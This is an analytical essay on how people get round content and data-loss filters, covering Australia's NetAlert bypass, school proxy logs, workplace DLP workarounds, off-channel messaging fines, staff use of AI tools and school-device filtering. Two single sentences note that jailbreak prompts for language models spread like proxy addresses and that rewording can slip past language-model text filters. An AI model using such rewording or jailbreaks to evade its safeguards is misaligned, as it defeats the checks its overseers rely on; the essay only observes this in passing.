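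The communications minister, Helen Coonan, denied that Wood had hacked the filter. *Fed*, a report for the news agency AAP (Desmond, 2007), quotes her explanation that he had administrator's rights on the computer and used other software to override the password. She said the filter had been "bypassed", not compromised, and that her department had since retested the products with his help. She conceded that other children might have done the same. Her distinction matters to the programmers who have to repair a product, but it would not reassure a parent, who in either case would see the same toolbar and have no working filter.

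Cranor's 95% block rate and Wood's 30-minute bypass are compatible. The first is the share of forbidden pages that a filter stops while it is running. The second is the time one motivated teenager needed to disable the filter, after which it blocked nothing on that computer. Predicting what a group of children will see also requires knowing how many of them bypass the filter and how much forbidden material those children look for. If a tenth of users bypass a 95% filter and make half of all forbidden requests, the filter stops only 47.5% of forbidden requests overall.

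Far more families went without the NetAlert filter than can have had a child like Wood. McNevin (2008), in *Netalert a “Failure”*, reported that the government had expected 2.5 million households to sign up. By February 2008, households had taken about 144,000 copies of the filter and were still using an estimated 29,000, or one in five. Meloni's notes of a Senate committee hearing, *Senate Standing Committee* (2008), record that Stephen Conroy, the minister in the new Labor government, gave a lower target of 1.4 million families. About 2% of that number were using the filter.

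Conroy declared the scheme a failure and closed it on 31 December 2008, six months early. The price reported in headlines was the scheme's budget, and the government never spent most of it. *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009), the government's written reply to a senator, puts spending on the filters, website and call centre at A$11.5 million up to mid-2008, with another A$14.3 million for the information campaign. The A$11.5 million is still about A$400 for each copy in use.

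An executive at Webroot, a filter vendor, complained in iTnews' *NetAlert filters not given a chance* that the government had scrapped the whole scheme because one person breached one product. The publicity about Wood may have put some parents off. But the new government objected mainly that hardly anyone used the software, and Labor had already promised filtering by internet providers, which parents would not have to install. Some in the industry later regretted the decision. In iTnews' *ICT industry all nostalgic for NetAlert*, a manager at the provider Internode called it "a really great resource" that would have cost little to maintain.

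Australia's communications regulator tested six filters for internet providers in 2008 by running 3,930 addresses through them. Like the earlier tests, this one included no users trying to get past the filters, and Turner notes that it did not assess methods of evasion. The mandatory scheme never came into force. Conroy dropped it in 2012, and providers agreed to block a much narrower list of child abuse sites, which Delimiter's *Finally* identifies as Interpol's list of the worst cases.

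### One finder is enough

Wood worried less about his own computer than about someone computer-savvy working out the bypass and posting it online, according to LAist's *$84 Million Government Porn Filter Cracked by Teen*. In *Australian Porn Filter Cracked*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) likewise argued that the issue was that "one smart kid" could write a program that let everyone defeat the filter, not whether one could defeat it. He compared filters to copy protection on music and films, which has the same problem.

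A reader replying to Schneier added that Wood was probably not the only child who had tried. With enough children trying, someone will succeed even if each has a very small chance. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, each with a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way past the filter in a term. Each student has a 0.995 chance of failing, so the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 99.3%.

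| Students behind the filter | Chance for each student | Chance that somebody finds a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.3% |

The last two rows show why a better filter may not help for long. Making the trick ten times harder to find gives a single school a good chance of getting through the term without any student finding it. But if ten schools of that size use the same product and their students talk to one another, the chance that someone finds the trick and it spreads returns to 99.3%. To keep the chance of discovery below 5% in one school, the vendor would have to reduce each student's chance of finding the trick to about 1 in 19,500.

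These odds assume that students search independently and that a trick exists. If no trick existed in half of all terms, the chance of somebody finding one could not exceed 50%, however many students looked. Differences in skill raise the odds slightly. For the same average chance per student, a school with a few experts and many novices is more likely to have someone find a trick than a school where everyone is equally skilled.

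Reed's finding that evasion was difficult for children could therefore be true of nearly every child and still be a poor guide to how well a filter works in a school. It describes how hard it is to find a trick, but everyone else only has to hear about it, and by 2008 that took very little effort. ITPro reported that a Google search for ways to unblock MySpace, then a popular social network, returned almost a million results, including more than 70 YouTube videos with step-by-step instructions. Haselton's mailing list was still sending out proxy addresses in November 2012, according to Herdict's *Ample room for improvement in spam filtering practices* (2012), a post on a Harvard blog. People later shared jailbreak prompts for language models in much the same way.

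### One school's logs, 2010 and 2011

Unlike these sources, Turner measured how many students in an actual school got through the filter, using the Western Australian school's logs for August to December 2010 and the same months of 2011. Removing staff and automatic accounts left about 72 million requests from students. Turner compared each request with the school's own blocklist of 1,393 entries and checked whether the filter had allowed or denied it.

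| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the logs | 1,672 | 1,771 |
| Students who reached listed sites | 1,589 (95%) | 1,523 (86%) |
| Requests for listed sites | 4,745,629 | 2,960,906 |
| Of these, allowed | 2,643,046 (56%) | 1,143,390 (39%) |
| Share of all student requests sent through the upstream server | 96% | 36% |

Every allowed request for a listed site had gone through a second proxy server upstream of the filter. The filter denied every listed site when a browser sent its request in the ordinary way, but a different rule let the request through if the browser named the upstream server as its destination. The upstream server had its own blocklist, which probably explains why it also refused some requests. Staff had suspected that evasion was widespread, but they thought students were using proxy websites and had not noticed the upstream server.

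The filter blocked every direct request, but Turner tested it only on addresses in its own list, so the result shows only that the software could match entries correctly. The test didn't cover forbidden sites that the school had never listed, and the list was tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of addresses that vendors sold.

The 95% figure also needs care, because students could be counted without seeking anything forbidden. The blocklist included advertising and tracking services that many ordinary pages load automatically. Four of these services accounted for about a third of the requests for listed sites in 2010 and 44% in 2011. The list also included ninemsn, a news site that was the default home page of Internet Explorer, so a student could request a listed site just by opening the browser.

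In 2010 nearly every student sent more than 80% of their requests through the upstream server, whatever page they wanted. Someone evading the filter on purpose would more likely use that server only for blocked sites, so Turner suspected that most students got round the filter unwittingly, on computers already set up to use the upstream server. The logs cannot show whether a technician, a teacher or a student set up those computers.

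Some students clearly meant to evade the filter. The 2010 logs contain about 435,000 requests for two listed websites whose stated purposes included getting round school restrictions. Web pages do not load such sites automatically, as they do advertisements. Turner suggests that students used sites like these when the upstream server's own list stopped them, but does not report how many did so.

The fall from 95% to 86% may not mean that evasion declined. In the last term of 2011, a network change let computers reach the upstream server without passing through the filter, so the filter did not log their requests. Turner's numbers for 2011 are also inconsistent. The percentages imply about 31.9 million student requests, but Turner gives a total of 30.5 million, and the number of students who got through appears as both 1,523 and 1,752. If the higher number is right, the share was 99% rather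 than 86%.

Turner also suggests that the filter may have worked as a deterrent, since only 6% of all student requests in 2010 and 4% in 2011 reached listed sites. The logs are weak evidence for this because many of those requests were for advertisements and Turner had no unfiltered school for comparison. Turner also stresses that the data came from a single school with one product, so the percentages cannot be generalized to other schools.

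The fault was simple to repair. Turner points out that the school could have closed the route by adding the upstream server to the blocklist for direct student requests. But someone at the school would first have had to read the logs, notice that one address appeared in almost every line, and know what that meant.

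## Data-loss filters and staff workarounds at work, 1999 to 2026

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks what goes out, while a school's web filter mainly checks what comes in. The people DLP software monitors also have a better excuse than pupils, because moving documents is part of their job. A sales manager might email a price list to a customer as part of normal work, or leak the same list to a competitor. The software can check the list and the address, but it can't determine why the manager sent the email.

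Employers install data-loss prevention (DLP) software on the mail server, on the gateway that carries web traffic, on staff laptops or in cloud storage. It extracts the text from a message and its attachments and compares it with a set of rules, which usually works as a blocklist. Depending on the rule, the software then records a match, warns the sender, holds the message for review or blocks it.

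### How the software recognises sensitive material

The simplest rule describes a pattern, such as the 16 digits of a typical payment card. Many order and tracking numbers also have 16 digits, so the software checks the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the other 15. Counting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all 16 values. In a genuine card number, the total ends in 0. For any first 15 digits, only one of the ten possible last digits gives such a total, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes.

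A parcel company whose staff email 50,000 random tracking numbers a month would therefore get about 5,000 false matches. Since real card numbers are rare in ordinary mail, most of its alerts would be wrong. Administrators can require more evidence, such as the word "expiry" nearby or at least ten matches in one file. A ten-match minimum prevents alerts about a single tracking number. But a spreadsheet of 200 tracking numbers contains about 20 that pass, so it would almost certainly still trigger the rule, while an email with one customer's real card number would not.

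A fingerprint identifies a particular document. The employer first registers the file, say an unpublished set of accounts. The software cuts its text into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number called a hash, and stores a selection of those numbers. It does the same with every outgoing file and counts the matches, so it can catch a page that someone has copied from the accounts into a new email. It can't detect a document that nobody registered, such as one written that morning. The administrator also has to decide how much overlap triggers an alert. A threshold of a few sentences sets off alerts for the legal notice at the foot of every company document, while a threshold of half the document lets a single damaging paragraph through.

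Sensitivity labels rely on a document's author to judge how sensitive it is. The author marks it "public", "internal" or "confidential", and the software reads the mark from the file's properties. Labels can protect material that no pattern describes, such as a plan to close a factory. They fail when the author forgets the label or picks the wrong one, and often when someone copies the text into a new message without the label.

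A classifier can pick out a contract or source code that nobody has registered or labelled, if it resembles the training examples. But it may also flag a press release about a merger because it reads much like the confidential memo that preceded it, or miss a secret in an unusual format because nothing in the training set resembles it.

### Changes of form and uninspected channels

Patterns, fingerprints and classifiers all need text that the software can read. Patterns can't match the words in a photograph of a printed page unless the software first converts the image into text. A fingerprint may miss a summary in someone's own words because it shares few runs of words with the original. Rewording can also get past the text filters on language models. The software can't read encrypted files, so the employer must either let them all pass or block them all, including those that company policy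 requires staff to encrypt.

Material can also leave by a route where no filtering software runs, such as a private phone or a conversation. In slides for a meeting of American security researchers, Smith (2016) lists workarounds of both kinds. Some people turned documents into images, while others sent work to their home email or used an outside file-sharing service instead of the official one.

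Improving a filter's ability to recognize sensitive data does not stop that data from leaving by a route the filter doesn't inspect. An employer can close some of these routes with an allowlist of approved devices and services, but research on workplace security has repeatedly found that many staff do not wait for approval.

### Why staff go round controls

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, challenged the tendency of security departments to blame workarounds on ignorance or carelessness. It drew on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews in two organisations, and covered passwords rather than data-loss filters. People wrote passwords down when they had to remember several and change them often. Security staff told them little about real threats, so they made up their own ideas about which information needed protecting.

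For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies to learn why the same employee follows some rules and ignores others. They found that people weighed the effort of complying against what they and the company would gain. They call the limited effort an employee will give to security a "compliance budget" and urge managers to treat it like money. A set of slides on the idea, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort and accumulates from one task to the next.

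If this is right, a DLP team that tests a new warning in isolation will underestimate how much employees will resist it. A ten-second warning is a small interruption, but an employee may see it just after a password reset and a failed connection. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest such a mechanism, but not to establish how large the budget is or when it runs out.

A larger study, *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), reports counts from 118 interviews with employees of one multinational company in Britain and the United States. The company advertised the study in its staff newsletter, and the researchers scheduled interviews with the first 120 people who replied. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and participants were paid the equivalent of $40. The interviewers asked about security policies without pressing anyone to admit breaking them.

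| What participants reported | Number | Share of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking active measures to protect information | 108 | 92% |
| Security blocking their main task | 53 | 45% |
| Using other, unapproved practices when this happened | 43 | 36% |
| Security slowing their work down | 47 | 40% |
| Making their own arrangements because IT support was slow | 38 | 32% |
| Writing down passwords they rarely used | 37 | 31% |
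| Using colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 | 11% |

Security had blocked the work of 53 people, and 43 people resorted to unapproved practices. If all 43 were among the 53, about four in five of those who were blocked used a workaround. One participant said that a new team member used other people's logins for about four months, until getting access to the company's systems shortly before leaving. Another participant carried two company laptops because neither allowed everything the job required.

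The term "shadow security" refers to what these employees did instead of following the rule, which usually still included some protection of their own. One participant without an encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted the copy, knowing that this "isn't perfect". Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such measures can give a false sense of safety, since staff may not understand the risks. For instance, a deleted file can often still be recovered.

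Workarounds spread among employees much as proxy addresses spread among students, but with more support from people in authority. One employee recalled that the first trick they were taught was asking senders to disguise a blocked attachment so that it would get through. Fifty-seven participants said they picked up security messages by talking with their manager or colleagues. None of the three managers in the sample had received security training. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that line managers were complicit in the workarounds because they, too, valued productivity over security.

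The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, which probably makes them look more conscientious than the company's staff as a whole. The counts of workarounds may also be too low, because participants were not asked about them directly. Still, the main finding agrees with *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, which also found that conflict with productive work was central to non-compliance.

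### Workarounds in hospitals

In hospitals, where security can interrupt urgent work, staff find ways around it. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians through their shifts, and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They found passwords taped to medical devices and the codes for emergency supply rooms written on the doors. At one hospital, staff covered the sensors meant to log them out when they stepped away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep everyone's session open.

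One doctor used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, which works out to about 90 logins and a tenth of the shift. This is one doctor's guess, but few estimates of the time lost to a security measure are so concrete.

Some of the workarounds were dangerous. One records system would not let doctors finish a session for certain patients until they had ordered a blood thinner, even if the patient was already taking one. Doctors ordered a second dose, left the system, and logged back in to cancel it. The second dose could have killed the patient if anyone had given it.

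Koppel and colleagues write that workarounds were the norm and that staff often taught them as correct practice. One medical software supplier handed out stickers on which users could write their username and password to display on the monitor. The study collected cases without counting them, so it gives no estimate of the share of clinicians or logins involved. It does show that access logs alone would have been misleading, because several people working under one login appear in them as a single user.

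### The same act with different motives

These studies describe people who wanted to finish their work. They cover much less about employees who mean harm, who are unlikely to volunteer for interviews about security. But such employees can exploit the security gaps that well-meaning staff create, for example by sharing PINs to save time. In one of the hospital cases, a technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports on patients.

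An accountant who sends a client file to a private address may plan to work on it that evening or to take it to a new employer, and a log entry seldom shows which. A faster remote connection would help an accountant who wants to work in the evening, and might end the behaviour. It would make no difference to one who is taking the file to a new employer, so in that case the company needs tighter limits on who can open it.

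Workarounds by honest staff also make dishonest staff harder to find. Kirlappos and colleagues note that signs of an attack are hard to detect amid widespread non-compliance. If 200 people a week send files home and one of them is stealing, investigators start with 200 similar alerts.

### Business on personal messaging apps

American finance provides the best-documented case of work moving to a channel that an employer does not inspect. US law requires brokers to preserve their business communications, so firms archive company email and chat, and compliance staff can search the archive. Many bankers and brokers nevertheless discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones. Regulators call these messages "off-channel communications". They never entered the archive, so even good search software could not find them there.

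In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage subsidiary admitted to widespread and longstanding failures to keep such messages and agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, collected another $75 million. Banking Dive reports that Wells Fargo, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each paid the two agencies $200 million, and Bank of America paid $225 million.

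In the settlements that the CFTC (2022) announced that September, each firm had failed to keep hundreds if not thousands of business messages because employees, "including supervisors and senior-level employees", had not followed its communications policy. The CFTC (2024) found the same in two later cases, where some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the ban on unapproved apps were using them themselves. A junior banker whose manager sent instructions by WhatsApp could have obeyed the firm's written ban only by refusing to reply.

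The SEC says it brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action. The CFTC had imposed $1.124 billion on 22 institutions by March 2024, which brings the total to about $3.4 billion. Compliance Week puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion, and later CFTC cases may explain some of the difference.

The SEC has since criticized its own campaign. *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (SEC, 2026), the source of the count of 95, describes the cases as a misallocation of resources that "identified no direct investor harm". That is a fair criticism of the size of the penalties if enforcement is meant to compensate or protect people who lost money. It is weaker as evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because firms keep these records so that someone can later check them for fraud or bad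 advice, which is impossible once the messages are gone.

Firms that settled early have benefited little from the change of mind. In January 2025, just before the change of administration, the SEC settled with twelve firms on milder terms. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that 16 firms with earlier settlements, including Ameriprise and Raymond James, then asked for similar treatment. They wanted a single audit instead of a two-year review by a consultant, and an end to heightened supervision by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC refused in April 2025 by two votes to one, calling the request "settlor's remorse". Apex Clearing, one of the firms that had asked, went to court and lost in August 2026. The Fifth Circuit's *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) held that a better deal for someone else was not a sufficient change of circumstances.

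The duty to keep records remains in force, although the SEC's rulemaking agenda now includes possible changes to it, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. The SEC now prioritises fraud, market manipulation and other conduct that harms investors. Its civil penalties for all offences totalled $343 million in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026, *SEC Announces Enforcement Annual Results for Fiscal Year 2026*), about 15% of what it had imposed for unrecorded messages alone. FINRA has kept its focus, according to the title of an August article in the accounting press, *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026). The CFTC still brings off-channel cases, but for much smaller sums.

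Nobody has published a before-and-after measure of how many bankers returned to company channels once the penalties began, so it is unclear how well fines bring staff back. The cases do document how far staff communication can move out of view.

### Company data in AI tools

Chatbots gave staff a new reason to send text outside the company. An employee can paste a long contract into a public AI service and get a summary within seconds, but the contract is then on another company's servers. Data-loss filters that check only email and file transfers don't detect this. Newer products can inspect what people paste into a browser, but only on devices the employer manages.

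In the spring of 2023 some Samsung engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT, and in May the company banned such tools on its own devices and networks. It could only ask employees not to enter company information into the tools on their personal devices.

In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, including by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. The figure combines several kinds of breach, so it doesn't show how many staff leaked secrets. KPMG also sells advice on AI, so it may have an interest in a high figure. But people rarely gain by admitting a breach, even in a survey, so the true share could well be higher.

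Security vendors publish their own counts, based on their customers' traffic. These counts record matches to the vendor's rules, including false alarms, and omit anything an employee typed into a private phone. They are useful for spotting when a new tool has become popular, but they may overestimate or underestimate how much sensitive material leaves a company.

There is little independent evidence on how employers' blocks on AI tools affect the use of those tools. The closest substitute is evidence from a national block. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant rise in Google searches for tools that bypass blocks and in the use of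 Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

Their data show that people looked for a way round, but not how many resumed using ChatGPT or what they typed into it. Evading an employer's block can also be easier than evading a country's, since an employee may only have to switch to a phone. But an employer can dismiss people, and it can offer an approved tool that does the same job. The compliance-budget research suggests that an approved tool would reduce unsanctioned use more than a warning would, if it is about as good as the public one. A large employer could easily test this by giving some departments the tool before others.

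### Accidents, records and the case for DLP

DLP is most useful for people who are not trying to evade it. An employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet, or lets the mail program fill in the wrong address, has no reason to disguise the contents. Emails to the wrong recipient have for years been among the breaches that organisations most often report to Britain's data-protection regulator. A rule that detects 500 customer records in an attachment and prompts the sender to confirm before it leaves the company could prevent some of these mistakes. If the rule covers only outside addresses, it would not catch an email sent to the wrong colleague.

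The interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues give this argument some indirect support. Nearly all the participants wanted to protect information, 20 said that colleagues' reminders or reactions encouraged them to behave securely, and 19 said that they complied when it took almost no effort. People like these might well heed a short warning, but the researchers did not test one, and people would soon lose patience with a warning that was wrong nine times out of ten.

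Independent measurements of DLP are scarce. Researchers have tested web filters on public lists of addresses, but few companies would let outsiders run a comparable test on their confidential files or publish what leaked. To establish whether DLP prevents accidental leaks, researchers would need to compare how many occur with and without the software in similar departments over the same period. Vendors' totals of blocked messages are no substitute, because they do not show how many blocks were correct or what the sender did next. Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations did not measure how their security tools affected ordinary work after installing them, and warned against taking a lack of complaints as proof that the tools caused no problems.

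The other argument for DLP is that it leaves a record. After a leak, a log can show which file left, when, and from whose account, which is valuable even if the software blocked nothing. The finance cases confirm that regulators penalize firms heavily for missing records. But the hospital study shows that someone other than the account holder may have been using the account.

A record is also useful only if staff stay on the channels it covers, and strict blocking can make them less willing to do so. Suppose employees try to email 1,000 sensitive files in a month, all for work, and the filter blocks 900. If they send half of the blocked files by private phone instead, 550 files still leave the company, 450 by phone and 100 by email. The monthly report shows 900 leaks prevented, twice the real number. Suppose the next month is the same, except that staff send 450 files by phone without trying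 email first. The filter then checks only 550 files and blocks 495, and to a manager reading the report, staff seem to have become more careful.

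## Encrypted traffic, school laptops and phones, 2012 to 2026

From about 2012, school web filters increasingly could not read ordinary web pages because the pages were encrypted, just as data-loss software cannot read an encrypted file. The 2010 log line that Turner printed shows the exact file that a student's browser requested from Facebook. A filter in the same position today would usually record only that the browser had connected to Facebook.

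When a browser opens a page whose address begins with "https", it and the website agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they exchange after that. A filter on the school's network can still read the site's name, because the browser normally sends it unencrypted while setting up the connection. The filter cannot read the rest of the address, any search terms or the page itself. In 2012, mainly banks, shops, webmail and login pages used encryption. By early 2017, about half the pages Firefox users opened were encrypted, according to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Nearly all are now.

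After websites encrypted their traffic, a filter on the network could still block sites by name, but it could no longer block single pages or check pages for banned words. A school that could see only the site's name had to allow or block all of YouTube, including both chemistry lessons and football matches. The filter also could no longer detect a proxy by analysing the pages the proxy delivered. Newer browsers can encrypt the site's name too, leaving the filter with only a numerical address that thousands of sites may share.

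### Getting the page back

One remedy is to decrypt the traffic as it crosses the network. A browser accepts a website's certificate if it was signed by an authority on the device's list of trusted authorities, so the school adds its own authority to that list. When a student opens an encrypted page, the filter connects to the site in the student's place, decrypts the page and checks it. The filter then re-encrypts the page and sends it to the browser with a certificate from the school's authority, which the browser accepts.

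Keyword rules and classifiers then work as before. But the filter also handles passwords, private messages and anything else the student sends, so schools commonly exempt banking and health sites. Anyone who stole the school's signing key could impersonate almost any website to those devices. Upkeep is also considerable, because technicians have to install the certificate on every device, and some apps accept only their own maker's certificate and stop working until someone exempts them. *Student Filter Bypass What Every School Should Know*, a page by the Australian filter vendor Saasyan, recommends watching for failed inspections as a possible sign of evasion, but these apps cause the same failures even when nobody is evading the filter.

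Schools that issued laptops and tablets could put the filter on the device instead. Software in the browser can read a page after the browser has decrypted it and keeps working on the family's Wi-Fi. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), a survey report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights nonprofit, defines school filtering to include school-issued devices, students' own devices on the school network, and any use of a school account.

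The drawback is that the school's supervision follows students home, especially where the school also runs monitoring software. CDT's slides for *Out of Step* (2025) report that 42% of teachers in schools with monitoring said it continued outside school hours. In the same schools, 12% of students said monitoring had led to them or another student being outed as LGBTQ+. The Hechinger Report, an education newsroom, describes a more extreme case in Lower Merion, Pennsylvania, where the school board was sued more than ten years ago for spying on students at home through the cameras on their school laptops.

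The newest products classify each page as it loads. According to Lightspeed Systems' *How Students Bypass School Web Filters in 2026*, the company's browser extension examines how a page is built and what it does, and checks again if the page changes. It can therefore recognise a proxy at an address that nobody has listed. Securly, a competitor, says that any site its classifier flags goes straight onto a blocklist covering more than 8.6 million students. The first student to open a new proxy may then get it blocked for all the others, whereas a student who found one could usually share it. A site flagged by mistake is blocked just as widely, without human review.

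Lightspeed advises schools to run the detector for at least two weeks without blocking anything, because "a significant share" of what it flags at first is legitimate traffic. This suggests that wrong judgments are common, but Lightspeed gives no error rate. The same extension can record what students and staff type into chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a school that installs it to stop games may store a good deal of its students' private writing.

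### The Los Angeles iPads

In September 2013 the Los Angeles school district began a $1 billion project to give every student an iPad within a year. On campus, the district's network filter covered the tablets. At home, filtering depended on management software installed on each tablet, which students at Roosevelt High School took a week to remove. They then used Facebook, YouTube and the music service Pandora.

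The early counts differ. In *Why L.A. Students Hacked Into iPads*, Sanders reported for NPR that the count was almost 200 students across the district. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. students breach school iPads’ security* (2013) reported nearly 300 at Roosevelt alone and smaller numbers at two other high schools. The district later settled on about 340, according to Herold's *Los Angeles District Responds to iPad Security Breaches* (2013). That figure counts students who removed the software, regardless of what they looked at afterwards. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many students at those schools had an iPad by then.

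Unlocking the iPads took no particular skill, although newspapers called it hacking. Students casually explained the trick to a reporter outside the school, and one senior, Mayra Najera, told NPR that classmates had offered to unlock her iPad because they were friends. In a confidential memo, the chief of the district's police force, Steven Zipperman, warned of a "runaway train" once instructions reached Twitter or YouTube, and suggested delaying delivery of the remaining iPads.

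The district immediately stopped all home use. Students at three high schools gave up their iPads (Los Angeles Times, 7 October 2013). Technicians re-enrolled the tablets to restore the software, and schools that were not ready to keep tablets on campus had to wait for theirs. Officials also considered limiting the tablets at home to the lessons already installed on them, which would have been an allowlist. Apple was about to release an operating system that would let the district prevent students from tampering with the settings.

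Keeping the tablets at school put them back behind the network filter, but it also meant that students who had left the software alone could no longer take them home. Leslie Wilson, who ran a nonprofit that advises districts on such projects, told Herold that the trouble was "absolutely preventable" and criticised the emphasis on locking the devices down. Students had a similar complaint. A Roosevelt senior said that students had taken the tablets home and "they can't do anything with them".

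In April 2026 Los Angeles became the largest of several American school districts to cut back sharply on classroom devices, especially for the youngest children. By then, according to The Hechinger Report, the main worries were distraction and screen time, and the districts' filters had not eased them.

### Private groups and throwaway sites

Schools began updating their blocklists faster after the early proxy race, though not all did. THE Journal's *Schools Still Swatting Anonymous Proxy Usage* (2014) describes a survey by Bloxx, a filter vendor, of 250 school IT staff in the United States and Britain. About two-thirds said they blocked new proxy sites within a few hours, while a third said they took days, a week or longer. Bloxx also claimed that thousands of new proxies appeared every week. If so, even the quicker schools would have had some unblocked at any moment.

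Haselton had announced new proxies on a mailing list that any vendor could join. Modern ones often spread through invitation-only groups, frequently in shared Google documents, according to PSBA's *Keeping students safe from proxy bypass tools*. PSBA, the network that connects schools and other public bodies in Wales, says that the tools cost nothing to set up and that new versions appear as quickly as schools block the old ones. Its page gives no counts and recommends Smoothwall's filter, but reporters in the United States have found much the same thing.

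A reporter for The Hechinger Report found a shared document with dozens of links to games, on a service that schools leave open because lessons depend on it. One game site advertised that it worked on school Chromebooks, and another could disguise itself as a page of maths notes. WTOP's *Fairfax Co. parents concerned about students accessing ‘Five Nights at Epstein’s’ game* (2026) describes a mother in Fairfax County, Virginia, who looked through the sites her son had visited on his school laptop and noticed one that seemed to be a history tutor. She was puzzled because history was his best subject, and when she opened the site she found games. The article adds that a shared online drive seemed to give students pirated films and whole seasons of television.

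Fairfax now checks for new proxies every day and says it blocks them substantially faster than before. A site that poses as a tutor is harder to block than a new address, because a classifier may examine it and still put it in the wrong category. Lightspeed also describes outside sellers who build bypass sites to order, videos that list working proxies, and pupils who sell links in the corridor. As a vendor, Lightspeed has good reason to make this market sound large. But if these sellers exist at all, some of the skill needed to evade filters now comes from adults with a financial motive, and pupils still only have to open a link.

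Children also get help with VPNs from friends. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey for the British government, found that 41% of the children who had used a VPN had help setting it up. Parents helped most often, and friends helped in 31% of these cases. Where no parent reported a VPN in the household, friends were the most common helpers, at 48%. Saasyan argues that chatbots now explain proxies and VPNs to students who would once have had to search technical forums. That is plausible, but Saasyan gives no data on it, and a student who has a link from a classmate does not need the explanation.

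### Three per cent or sixty-two

Childnet's November 2025 survey, commissioned with Nominet, the company that runs Britain's .uk web addresses, found that 21% of 2,018 children had used a VPN. Of those users, 16% had done so to get round their school's Wi-Fi blocks and monitoring, which is about 69 children, or 3.4% of everyone surveyed. Only 5% of users gave this as their main reason, and Childnet calls that figure indicative only because it represents so few children. Far more said they wanted to stay safe and protect their privacy (38%) or to watch programmes not available in their country (30%).

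Two other British surveys give similar figures. BMG Research found in May 2026 that 26% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN. Of these, 27% wanted to reach particular sites, apps or games, and 40% of that group said a school or home network had blocked what they wanted to reach, which is about 3% of all children. VPN Trust Initiative's *New YouGov research finds VPNs are not widely used by children* (2026) reports 4.9% for circumvention of any kind, including of parental controls. The Initiative represents VPN companies and opposes restrictions on their products, so it has an interest in a low figure. Its survey also found much less VPN use overall, 14% in the past year compared with BMG's 22% in the past three months.

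American figures for getting round school filters are many times higher.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childnet | 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 | Used a VPN against school Wi-Fi blocks | about 3% |
| BMG Research | 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17 | Used a VPN for something a school or home network blocked | about 3% |
| VPN Trust Initiative | 2,558 UK children aged 11 to 17 | Used a VPN for any circumvention | 4.9% |
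| Lightspeed Systems | Not stated | Tried to bypass the school's filter | "roughly one in three" |
| CDT | 1,248 US high school students | Used any workaround in the past school year | 62% |

Lightspeed does not explain where its figure comes from, but CDT, which sells no filters, got a figure almost twice as high, which makes Lightspeed's harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. Most of the gap between Britain and America probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A VPN is only one way around a filter, and a child with mobile data doesn't need one, because the school's network filter doesn't cover a phone that is off the school's Wi-Fi. CDT asked about workarounds in general, and a student who looked up a blocked page on a phone might well have said yes. CDT's students were also older on average than the British children.

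The survey answers don't fully support the conclusion in CDT's slides that workarounds make the filters ineffective. Of the 62%, 24 percentage points were students who had used a workaround once or twice in the year, and only 18 points were students who had used one six times or more. Although 75% of teachers said their students used workarounds, this isn't evidence of a higher rate among students, since a teacher with a hundred students could say yes because of one.

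Traffic figures from vendors are even harder to interpret. DNSFilter (2025) announced that students were bypassing school security, citing proxy traffic on 9 November 2025 that was 83% above the previous year's average. But the figure covers traffic across the company's network, which also serves businesses, and 9 November was a Sunday. DNSFilter attributes part of the problem to state bans on phones in school, which it says push students onto school laptops for things they used to do on their phones. That could be true, but the announcement does not compare states with and without bans.

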